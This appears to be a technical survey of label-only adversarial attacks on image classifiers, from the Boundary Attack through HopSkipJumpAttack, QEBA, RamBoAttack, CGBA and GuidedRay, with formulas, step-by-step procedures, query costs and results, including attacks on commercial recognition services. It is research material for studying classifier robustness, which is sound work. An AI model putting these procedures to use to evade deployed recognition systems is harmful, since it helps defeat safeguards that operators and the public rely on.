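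A label-only attacker can round every candidate before sending it, so each image they accept is already a valid file. Two tests on other attacks suggest that this works. In *Walking on the Edge* (2019), a gradient-based attack had an average L2 distance on ImageNet of 1.43 when it rounded only at the end and 0.32 when it rounded at every iteration, because later steps could make up for the damage from earlier rounding. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports that rounding after every update of a black-box attack raised the distance and the number of queries only slightly.

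Rounding would probably affect the Boundary Attack more in its final phase. With a typical error of 0.8 grey levels and a $\delta$ of 1%, a sideways step changes a typical value by 0.008 grey levels, which rounding would erase. The walk would have to take larger steps and stop at a larger error. This is a minor problem for an attacker with an MSE limit of 0.001, which leaves plenty of room. The attacker could blend a little of the fish back in before saving the file, then check the label with one more query.

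### What labels alone can do, and what they cost

Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack to show that hiding a network's confidences and gradients does not protect it. They tested the attack on defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust. Distillation pushes the confidences so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes, which makes simple gradient-based attacks fail. But the label still changes at the boundary. On MNIST, the median MSE of the untargeted Boundary Attack was 0.0042 with distillation and 0.0036 without it. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.000013 with distillation and 0.0000056 without it, so the defence helped somewhat there, but the typical pixel error was still only about 0.9 grey levels. Carlini and Wagner had already broken distilled networks by taking gradients of the raw scores instead.

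The attack also worked on two commercial services from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. The attacks were untargeted, so any other name, or none, counted as a success. The services were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks. A few images had an MSE near 0.0000001, but most were between 0.001 and 0.01, with slightly visible noise in some of them.

The attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes (one image through the network) and 16,000 gradient computations, and DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. At ten queries a second, 1.2 million queries take about 33 hours, and the operator of an online service might well notice them or charge for each one. An attacker who only wants a picture that looks right can stop much earlier, as the dalmatian example suggests.

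Most of those queries make very little progress. About half of the sideways steps fail by design, and nearly all of the others point almost at right angles to the direction that would help. The attack also uses each answer only to accept or reject a single step, and a rejected step affects the next random draw only through the step size. Brendel and colleagues noticed this and suggested choosing new steps based on which recent ones had worked or failed. Later attacks combine the labels of many small random changes to estimate the boundary's direction.

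## How do later attacks reach the same MSE with fewer queries?

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, gets more information from each label than the Boundary Attack does. The attacker sends the classifier a batch of small random changes to the image, combines the answers into an estimate of the best direction, and takes one large step in that direction. A year later, Li and colleagues built QEBA on the same loop, mainly changing how the attacker draws the random changes.

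### The loop

Both attacks rely on $S(x)$, the confidence in "fish" minus the highest confidence in any other label. The gradient $\nabla S$ points in the direction in which $S$ grows fastest, which on the decision boundary is straight into the "fish" region. An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the gradient, but can tell the sign of $S$ from each label. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the classifier returns "fish" and $-1$ otherwise.

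The attacker first blends the fish photograph with the cat photograph until the result lies just inside the boundary. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image at the start of round $k$ and $x_t$ the target image, as before. Each round has three steps.

1. **Estimate the gradient.** The attacker draws $B$ random changes $u_1,\dots,u_B$, each of length 1, shrinks them to a small length $\delta$, adds each one to the current image and sends the resulting $B$ probes to the classifier. The estimate is
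$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi\bigl(x^{(k)}+\delta u_b\bigr)\,u_b .$$
A change that keeps the label counts in its own direction, and a change that loses it counts in the opposite direction.
2. **Step into the "fish" region.** The attacker moves along the estimate:
$$\hat{x}=x^{(k)}+\xi_k\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$
The step size $\xi_k$ starts at $\lVert x^{(k)}-x_t\rVert_2/\sqrt{k}$, and the attacker halves it until the label is "fish".
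3. **Return to the boundary.** The attacker blends in the target image,
$$x^{(k+1)}=\alpha_k x_t+(1-\alpha_k)\,\hat{x},$$
and finds $\alpha_k$ by binary search, so that the result is again just on the "fish" side.

The second step usually takes the image further from the cat, but it helps the attack get closer overall. The flat drawing used for the Boundary Attack shows why. The current image is on the line, far to the left of the dot, and the gradient points straight up. If the attacker moves the image up by the height of the line above the dot, the straight path from there back to the dot crosses the line at half the original sideways distance from the dot.

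A poor estimate can make a round end with a higher MSE, which never happens in the Boundary Attack. If the image is already directly above the dot and the estimate leans to one side, the path back crosses the line further from the dot than before. The steps therefore have to shrink as the search goes on. Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges if the attacker knows the exact gradient and shrinks the steps like $k^{-q}$, for some $q$ strictly between ½ and 1. The search then ends at an image where the gradient points directly away from the target image, which may be only a local optimum. The attack itself uses $q=½$ and an estimated gradient, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

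Chen and colleagues use tiny probes, setting $\delta$ to the current distance divided by $m$, the number of pixel values. At an MSE of 0.1 on ImageNet, a probe changes a typical value by about 0.0005 grey levels. An attacker can use such probes on a network they run themselves, but an online service accepts image files, and rounding would erase nearly all of the change. Against such services, Li and colleagues rounded each probe before sending it and based the estimate on the change that remained. The probes also have to be much larger so that enough of the change remains after rounding.

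Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so the image usually sits slightly inside the "fish" region and more than half of the probes keep the label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from each answer. If 90 of 100 probes return "fish" (+1) and ten don't (−1), the average is 0.8, so the 90 get a weight of 0.2 each and the ten get $-1.8$ each. Each rare answer then counts nine times as much as a common one, because rare answers carry more information about where the boundary lies.

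In the paper's experiments, the batch starts at 100 probes and grows with $\sqrt{k}$, and each return to the boundary takes 26 queries at the precision chosen for ImageNet. With these settings, 1,000 queries allow about 5 rounds, 5,000 about 16 and 20,000 about 42. The probes in a batch do not depend on each other, so the attacker can save time by sending them all at once.

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, a label-only method that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For the targeted test on ImageNet, their median L2 distances convert to these MSEs:

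| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.0008 |

HopSkipJumpAttack reaches about the same MSE in 5,000 queries as the Boundary Attack does in 20,000. The gap is much wider on the small images of CIFAR-10, where the median MSE after 5,000 queries against a ResNet was 0.000055 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.011 for the Boundary Attack. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged after 25,000 queries, and Chen and colleagues suspected this was partly because of the number of dimensions.

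### How much 100 labels reveal

The usual measure of an estimated gradient's accuracy is its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A random change of length 1 in $m$ dimensions has a component along the true gradient with an average size of about $0.8/\sqrt{m}$, equally likely to point either way. If the attacker tests a tiny step along the change from an image on the boundary, the resulting label shows which way the component points. After the attacker flips the changes that lost the first label, each one adds about $0.8/\sqrt{m}$ in the right direction, and the rest of it is noise. If the $B$ changes are perpendicular to each other, as random ones nearly are in so many dimensions, the useful parts add up to $0.8B/\sqrt{m}$ and the sum has length $\sqrt{B}$.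 The cosine similarity between the sum and the true gradient is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{B/m}$.

With 100 probes and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between HopSkipJumpAttack's estimated direction and the true one is about 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles (88.8 degrees). A single random step of the Boundary Attack does worse, with a typical cosine of 0.003. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the same 100 probes give a cosine of 0.14, which fits HopSkipJumpAttack's much faster progress there.

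Doubling the cosine takes four times as many probes. Even 150,528 perpendicular probes would raise it only to about 0.8, because each label gives only a sign, not a magnitude. Early attacks that used confidences also needed many queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018) explains that they measured the gradient one pixel value at a time, so the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of values.

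QEBA reduces the number of dimensions instead. The attacker draws the random changes from a subspace, a limited family of patterns with only $n$ dimensions. Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient inside it, meaning the length of the part of $\nabla S$ that lies in the subspace divided by the full length of $\nabla S$. Li and colleagues prove that for perpendicular probes, as $\delta$ goes to zero,

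$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(g,\nabla S)\bigr]=c_n\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

where $c_n$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1. For all the values of $n$ in their experiments it is about 0.8.

They used subspaces with $n=9{,}408$, one sixteenth of the full number of dimensions, and report that $\rho$ can reach 0.5. With 100 probes, the formula gives $0.8\times 0.5\times\sqrt{100/9408}$, or about 0.04. The paper reports "around 0.06", which does not follow from its theorem, because with $\rho=0.5$ even the largest possible $c_n$ gives only 0.052. With $c_n=0.8$, reaching 0.06 would require a $\rho$ of about 0.73.

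The gain over probing all pixels is $\rho\sqrt{m/n}$, which is $0.5\times 4=2$ here, so HopSkipJumpAttack would need 400 probes to match the estimate QEBA gets from 100. A randomly chosen subspace with 9,408 dimensions would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length, leaving no gain. QEBA therefore works only if the attacker can guess beforehand which subspace contains an unusually large part of the gradient.

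### QEBA's three subspaces

Li and colleagues tried three guesses, each with 9,408 dimensions:

- **Resized noise (QEBA-S).** The attacker draws random noise on a grid of 56 by 56 for each colour and enlarges it to 224 by 224 by interpolation. Neighbouring pixels then change by similar amounts, as they tend to do in real gradients.
- **Low frequencies (QEBA-F).** The attacker adds up random amounts of smooth wave patterns, using only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction. JPEG compression uses the same kind of patterns.
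- **Principal components (QEBA-I).** The attacker computes gradients on five public networks for a large set of photographs, then uses principal component analysis to find the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation. This takes no queries to the attacked classifier, but it does take suitable networks, images and a lot of computation.

The theorem assumes that the basic patterns are perpendicular. The wave patterns are, but the enlarged spots of QEBA-S overlap their neighbours, so the formula is approximate for QEBA-S.

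There is also a price for leaving dimensions out. Every round adds a pattern from the subspace and then blends in some of the target image. Apart from clipping, the difference from the target image therefore always has the form

$$x^{(k)}-x_t=a_k\,(x_s-x_t)+w_k,$$

where $a_k$ is a number that shrinks with each round and $w_k$ lies in the subspace. An attacker using low frequencies can correct broad areas of the picture selectively, but the fine detail of the fish can only fade evenly. Once it has faded, only $w_k$ is left. On a flat boundary with $\rho=0.5$, the nearest image that the attacker can reach with such a pattern is twice as far from the target as the nearest image overall, so its MSE is four times as high. In a long enough run, I would expect HopSkipJumpAttack to overtake a version of QEBA with a fixed subspace.

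### What the subspaces gained

The experiments did not reach that point. Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and compared QEBA with HopSkipJumpAttack, which had already beaten the older methods. These are the success rates:

| Queries | MSE budget | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 76% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
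| 5,000 | 0.001 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

QEBA's apparent lead depends on the MSE budget and the number of queries. After 20,000 queries, there is no gap at a budget of 0.01, a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points at 0.001, and one of 38 to 42 points at 0.0001. After 5,000 queries, the gap is widest at 0.001, because almost no run by either attack has reached 0.0001. A budget that nearly every run meets, or nearly every run misses, hides the difference between the attacks. The same thing happened on CelebA, a dataset of faces. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack met a budget of 0.001 on 90% of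 pairs, and the three versions of QEBA met it on 94% to 100%. At 0.0001, the figures were 76% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 90% to 96% for QEBA.

Comparing the queries needed to reach the same MSE gives a steadier estimate of the saving. With 10,000 queries, QEBA meets the 0.001 budget on 74% to 76% of the ImageNet pairs, somewhat less often than HopSkipJumpAttack does with 20,000. At 0.0001, QEBA succeeds on 20% to 32% of pairs with 10,000 queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack on 28% with 20,000. QEBA therefore needs roughly half as many queries, perhaps slightly more than half. This saving is smaller than the fourfold reduction in probes that the theorem suggests.

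With 50 pairs, some of these gaps are much better supported than others. After 20,000 queries, at an MSE threshold of 0.0001, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 14 pairs and QEBA on 33 to 35. The 95% intervals are about 17% to 42% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 52% to 78% for the weakest version of QEBA, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. After 5,000 queries at 0.001, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 8 pairs and QEBA on 18 to 21. HopSkipJumpAttack's interval, about 8% to 29%, just overlaps with QEBA-I's, but the comparison is somewhat firmer than the intervals suggest because both attacks used the same pairs. After 5,000 queries at 0.0001, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on one pair and QEBA on two to four, which is too few to tell them apart.

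Fifty pairs are also too few to rank the three subspaces. QEBA-I never clearly beats the other two, although it is the only one that uses gradients from real networks. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 examples were too few to find the main components of a space with 150,528 dimensions. An attacker loses little by using resized noise, which needs no other network.

The difference also shows in the images from the tests on commercial face-recognition services. In one test, the source image was a man and the target image was a woman whose eyes sit lower in the frame. All of HopSkipJumpAttack's results have two pairs of eyes, and the MSE hardly fell even after more than 6,000 queries. In the other test, the same attack produced the cat ears behind the woman's head. Images look like this when most of the progress has come from blending. QEBA's changes were smoother and its MSEs were lower,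 but the tests used only one pair of images per service.

### Learned patterns, scale and edges

Several later attacks keep the three-step loop and try to improve the probes. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that work without access to the network's internals, traces their development from HopSkipJumpAttack through QEBA to two methods from 2021.

*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces NonLinear-BA, an attack by most of the people who developed QEBA. NonLinear-BA replaces the fixed patterns with a generative network trained beforehand, such as the decoder of an autoencoder. The attack feeds the network short random vectors $v_b$ and uses its image-sized outputs $f(v_b)$ as the changes in the probes.

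They also extend the theorem to such networks. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of $f$ at the current point, and let $L$ and $l$ be the most and the least that $f$ stretches any direction there. For very small probes, their bounds become

$$\frac{\lVert J^{\top}\nabla S\rVert_2}{L\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert_2}\,c_n\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(g,\nabla S)\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\lVert J^{\top}\nabla S\rVert_2}{l\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert_2}\,c_n\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} .$$

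If $f$ stretches nothing, both sides equal QEBA's formula. For larger probes, the lower bound drops as $f$ curves more. Even so, Li, Li and colleagues prove that some nonlinear mappings have a strictly higher lower bound than linear ones like QEBA's. This shows that a suitable network exists, but an attacker still has to find it by training. In their experiments, each kind of mapping did better under some conditions.

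The other method is to choose the scale of the grid. A coarser grid has fewer dimensions, which raises $\sqrt{B/n}$, but it also misses more of the gradient, which lowers $\rho$. Halving the side of the grid cuts $n$ to a quarter and doubles $\sqrt{B/n}$, so it helps only while $\rho$ falls by less than half. The best grid lies somewhere between the coarsest and the finest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) built an attack around this choice in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*. They report that the best scale was fairly stable across models and datasets, and that their strongest version needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks. That version draws its probes with a generative network, and Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to train this network on additional data.

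Liu and colleagues' own attack, DBA-GP, needs no such training. It uses the assumptions that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that gradients are similar from one round to the next. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry had introduced both assumptions for attacks with access to confidences. Liu and colleagues found that neither holds everywhere.

On 50 ImageNet photographs, they compared the signs of the gradient at neighbouring pixels. The signs agreed less often as the difference between the two pixel values grew. Smoothing the probes evenly, as QEBA-S does, therefore blurs them across the edges of objects, where the gradient is likely to change. DBA-GP instead smooths each random change with a joint bilateral filter. When the filter averages the change at pixel $i$ with its neighbours, it gives neighbour $j$ the weight

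$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{(distance between } i \text{ and } j)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_{t,i}-x_{t,j})^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

and then divides by the sum of the weights. The settings $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$ control how quickly the weight falls. A neighbour counts only if it is close and has a similar value in the target image, so the probe is smooth within the cat's fur and can change abruptly at its outline.

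For the second assumption, Liu and colleagues measured how similar the gradients of successive rounds are in HopSkipJumpAttack. The gradients were not very similar in the first 50 rounds, because the image moves a long way each round, but they became more similar later. DBA-GP therefore adds earlier estimates to the current one only if they come from recent images close to the current image. At 100 probes a round, 50 rounds take 5,000 queries, so I suspect that this filter accounts for most of DBA-GP's advantage in short runs.

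### How low-dimensional are the changes?

All of these attacks assume that useful changes to an image lie mostly in a small part of the space. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption directly.

The theoretical argument for QEBA is that a network is almost linear near any given image, so the smallest change that flips the label is a combination of the gradients of the class scores. With 1,000 classes, these gradients span at most 1,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. The argument is sound, but it does not help a label-only attacker much. QEBA needs a subspace that the attacker can specify in advance, but the subspace spanned by the gradients changes from image to image, and finding it is the problem the attacker is trying to solve.

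They measured another kind of simplicity using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix, such as one colour channel of an image, into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. The gradient-based attacks they tested on ImageNet hardly changed about 70% of these strengths. When they kept only the strongest 20% of the patterns in each change made by the Carlini-Wagner attack, the median L2 distance rose by only 7%, from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping patterns can only shorten a change, so they presumably scaled up the simplified changes until the attack worked again. For a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, the strongest 20% of the patterns take about 36% as many numbers to specify as the full channel, so this is much weaker compression than QEBA's one sixteenth.

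The better evidence comes from attacks that use the structure. Liu, Shi and colleagues computed gradients on a public network for 9,000 photographs and weighted them by how much each part of the picture mattered to that network's decision. They trained an autoencoder on the result and used its decoder to draw the probes, much as in NonLinear-BA. They tested the targeted version of HopSkipJumpAttack with and without it, on 100 images per classifier, and let the runs go on until they were close to converging:

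| Classifier | Median L2 distance, plain | Median L2 distance, learned probes | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 4.14 | 2.78 | 55% |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 6.50 | 5.84 | 19% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 9.14 | 3.64 | 84% |
| ResNet-34, car models | 9.62 | 6.63 | 53% |

The learned probes helped every time, though by very different amounts. They also ended closer to the target in long runs, even though a fixed subspace should eventually limit progress. This may be because the outputs of a nonlinear decoder do not have to stay within one flat subspace.

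It is harder to tell whether the autoencoder is better than QEBA's simple patterns. Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) complain in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks, that papers on new attacks often leave out comparisons with other leading methods. Here the main comparisons are with the unmodified attacks, so they don't show how well resized noise or low frequencies would have done. Liu, Shi and colleagues tried principal components, the idea behind QEBA-I, and found that they worked about as well as using no subspace. But they extracted 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images. If each image supplied one gradient, there were at most 9,000 components to find, so none were left out. Li and colleagues started from 280,000 examples and got a clear gain.

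Other tests suggest that many networks and kinds of photograph share part of the structure. In an untargeted attack on a bird classifier trained from scratch, plain HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median L2 distance of 1.81. The distance was about 0.6 with probes learned from ImageNet photographs, and about 0.75 even with probes learned from photographs of human faces.

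## How much depends on the source image, and how well do label-only attacks work in 2026?

Label-only attacks can stall at a boundary point that is closest to the target image only among nearby boundary points, and the source image affects which of these points they reach. *BOSH* (2019) describes a test of Sign-OPT, a faster version of the Opt attack, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. From about 400 random starting points, the search ended at distances between 1.36 and 1.55. If these are L2 distances, as is usual for Sign-OPT, the worst result had an MSE about 30% higher than the best. The gap can be much larger in targeted attacks on photographs.

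### Pairs on which the search stalls

*RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) used each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as a target image and attacked it once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 90,000 pairs with 50,000 queries each. It called a pair hard for an attack if the final L2 distance was still above a threshold, usually 0.9. On images this small, 0.9 is an MSE of 0.00026, so a hard pair can still meet a budget of 0.001. But earlier papers had reported distances below 0.3 after 10,000 queries, which is less than a ninth of that MSE.

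The Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack all had hard pairs, and some combinations of classes produced many more than others. In one example, the attacks stalled while moving an image of a dog toward an image of a car, and raising the limit to 100,000 queries did not help.

Vo and colleagues reproduced the problem in two dimensions, with the boundary

$$z_2=(z_1-2)(z_1-1)^2(z_1+1)^3 .$$

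This curve has two dips with a hump between them. The permitted region lies above the curve and the target point below it, so a search that enters the wrong dip has to move away from the target to get out. In 100,000 runs from one starting point, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5% of runs. From some other starting points, all three could find it.

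Their own attack, RamBoAttack, switches methods when progress slows. It begins with HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT. Once the distance has hardly fallen over a set number of queries, it changes to a procedure called BlockDescent:

1. The attacker picks a small square at random in one colour channel, or 16 squares at once on ImageNet.
2. They move every value in the square a fixed amount toward its value in the target image.
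3. If the whole image is now closer to the target, they send it to the classifier, and they keep the change if the label holds.
4. After each pass over the picture, they reduce the amount and start again.

When BlockDescent slows down too, Sign-OPT makes the final refinements.

Blending fades the whole source image evenly, whereas BlockDescent can remove the parts of the fish that aren't needed for the classification and leave the rest. Vo and colleagues used Grad-CAM to locate the regions of the source image that mattered most to the network, and found that what BlockDescent left tended to lie in those regions. The other attacks left edges of the source image across the whole picture.

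With thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard pairs as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. At 0.7 it had about half as many. In a separate test on 900 CIFAR-10 pairs, spread evenly over the classes, the median L2 distances after 50,000 queries were almost the same, at 0.273 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.260 for the version of RamBoAttack that starts with HopSkipJumpAttack. The means were 0.460 and 0.300. Combining each mean with its standard deviation gives an average MSE of about 0.00022 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.00004 for RamBoAttack. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from a minority of pairs, which have little effect on the median.

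On 1,000 ImageNet pairs, the same calculation gives an average MSE of 0.00051 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.00024 for RamBoAttack, assuming the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

Some of the other comparisons favour RamBoAttack because Vo and colleagues chose pairs on which its rivals had failed. Any different attack would probably do better on such pairs. To check this, they collected 115 pairs on which RamBoAttack had failed, and the rivals did worse on those too. They also repeated 100 hard pairs with ten different source images each, and RamBoAttack's results varied less across source images than its rivals' did. On easy pairs, all the attacks did about equally well.

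### Trying several source images

An attacker who has many photographs of fish can also choose the best one to start from. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) tested this on ImageNet in *CGBA*. With one random source image, the search reached the boundary at an L2 distance of about 85 after some 20 queries. Choosing the best of 50 source images cut the distance by more than 30 and took about 110 extra queries. This lowered the MSE from 0.048 to about 0.020 before the main attack began. The attack that started from the best image then stayed ahead, even with the extra queries counted.

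They also looked at why targeted attacks are harder. For five single images and five pairs, they drew the boundary in the plane through the target image, the current image and the estimated direction of the boundary. The boundary was nearly flat in untargeted attacks but strongly curved in targeted ones, where the region with the wanted label was also narrow. Ten drawings are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit the results of attacks that assume a flat boundary.

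### What the geometric attacks exploit

Several attacks from 2021 to 2025 use geometry to choose the next image. A common construction is a semicircle whose diameter runs from the target image to the current image. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the target image than the current image is. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses the boundary at its nearest point to the target image within the semicircle's plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle.

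SurFree follows such semicircles in random planes, and Reza and colleagues' CGBA uses the plane that contains the estimated direction of the boundary. Their variant for curved boundaries, CGBA-H, looks for a point on the semicircle that still has the wanted label, then moves from there straight toward the target image until it reaches the boundary.

*Triangle Attack* (2021) needs no estimate of the boundary's direction and does not have to stay on the boundary. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, mix the current direction from the target image with the estimated direction of the boundary. They find the mixing weight at which the boundary is as far away as before, then use two thirds of that weight, which they found nearly optimal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, group TtBA with Bounce, another attack that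 estimates the boundary's direction from random probes.

| Attack | What it exploits | Estimates the boundary's direction? | Targeted version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree (2021) | Semicircles in random planes | No | No |
| Triangle (2021) | The shorter side of a triangle faces the smaller angle | No | No |
| Tangent (2021) | A line from the target image that touches a half-sphere around the current image | Yes | Yes |
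| CGBA and CGBA-H (2023) | A semicircle in the plane of the estimated direction | Yes | Yes |
| Bounce (2024) | Random probes that show which way the boundary faces | Yes | Yes |
| TtBA (2025) | A mixture of two directions, with a two-thirds rule | Yes | Yes |

SurFree and Triangle have no targeted version, so as published they don't solve the fish-to-cat problem. For the others, Reza and colleagues provide the most useful figures, from 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Their comparison includes AHA, which uses earlier queries to decide where to place new probes. The median L2 distances convert to these MSEs:

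| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Tangent | AHA | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0068 | 0.0035 | 0.012 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.00087 | 0.0020 | 0.00060 |
| 20,000 | 0.00042 | 0.00041 | 0.00045 | 0.00019 | 0.00011 |

Tangent barely improves on HopSkipJumpAttack. CGBA starts worse than all the others but ends up better than all except CGBA-H. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter once the image is close to the target. After 20,000 queries, CGBA-H's median result almost meets the strictest usual MSE budget, 0.0001.

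Some of this lead comes from how CGBA-H chose its probes rather than from the semicircle. It drew them from low frequencies with one sixteenth of the dimensions, as QEBA does, while HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent used every dimension. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, CGBA-H's median MSE after 5,000 queries was 0.0030 when it kept one sixteenth of the dimensions and 0.0043 when it kept 56%. Even the higher figure is well below HopSkipJumpAttack's 0.0079 in the main test, so the semicircle probably helps too.

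The comparison also leaves out QEBA and DBA-GP. After 5,000 queries against a ResNet-50, DBA-GP met an MSE budget of 0.001 on 48% of pairs, so its median MSE must have been only slightly above 0.001, about a third of CGBA-H's. The pairs were different and there were few of them, but CGBA-H may not have been the best attack at that number of queries even in 2023.

New search methods are still appearing. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidate images. The argument is that having only labels makes the search landscape rugged, and evolutionary algorithms handle rugged landscapes well.

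### GuidedRay, step by step

GuidedRay, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, puts most of its effort into the start. It considers only images of the form

$$x=x_t+r\,d,\qquad d_i\in\{-1,+1\},$$

where $x_t$ is the target image, $d$ is a pattern of plus and minus signs and $r$ is the amount by which every value goes up or down. The attacker needs a pattern that leads to "fish" at some $r$, and then tries to make $r$ as small as possible.

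1. **Vary the source image.** The attacker adds noise to the fish photograph, rotates it, crops and enlarges it, or changes its colours, choosing among the four at random.
2. **Turn it into signs.** Wherever the varied fish is brighter than the cat in a colour value, the pattern gets a plus. Where it is darker, the pattern gets a minus.
3. **Test the pattern with one query.** The attacker sets $r$ to the root mean squared error between the varied fish and the cat, and sends the resulting image to the classifier. Before clipping, this image is exactly as far from the cat as the varied fish is. If the label is not "fish", the attacker discards the pattern and returns to step 1.
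4. **Shrink the amount.** If the label is "fish", a binary search finds the smallest $r$ that keeps it.
5. **Flip blocks of signs.** The attacker flips all the signs, then each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip if it allows a smaller $r$.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of flipping gradually approximates the signs of the true gradient. They also note that it works less well when a block mixes pixels that should go up with pixels that should go down, because flipping the whole block helps some and hurts others, and the effects cancel.

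Yuan and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per dataset. GuidedRay and all the attacks it was compared with, except RayS, received the same single source image. RayS, the earlier attack from which GuidedRay takes its block flipping, instead starts by raising every pixel value. A trial succeeded if no pixel value changed by more than 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 0.2 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | CIFAR-100, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
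|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 8.7% | 51.8% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 9.1% | 51.0% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 26.1% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay's lead is largest early on. It needed 641 queries to succeed in 20% of the ImageNet trials, while HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,557. After 5,000 queries, its lead on ImageNet is under five percentage points, though with 1,000 trials that difference is probably not due to chance.

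The comparison omits CGBA-H and TtBA. Yuan and colleagues also excluded SQBA, DEAL, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT because these attacks use auxiliary models. DEAL trains a model of the boundary in advance, and the other three get hints from another network. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*. Park (2024), in *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack*, reports that SQBA had about five times the success rate of competing attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. An attacker with a suitable second network may therefore do better than GuidedRay. Liu, Zhang and colleagues caution that such help becomes much less useful when the two networks have different architectures or handle different kinds of picture.

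### Why more source images help so much

In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay up to 10,000 queries just to find a valid pattern. On ImageNet with one source image, it found a pattern in 42.0% of trials. The full attack's success rate was 40.2%, so nearly every run that finds a valid pattern seems to get within the limit of 0.2, and most failures are runs that never find one. With ten source images, 75.1% of trials found a pattern, and the success rate after 5,000 queries was 71.4%.

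| Source images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 5,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
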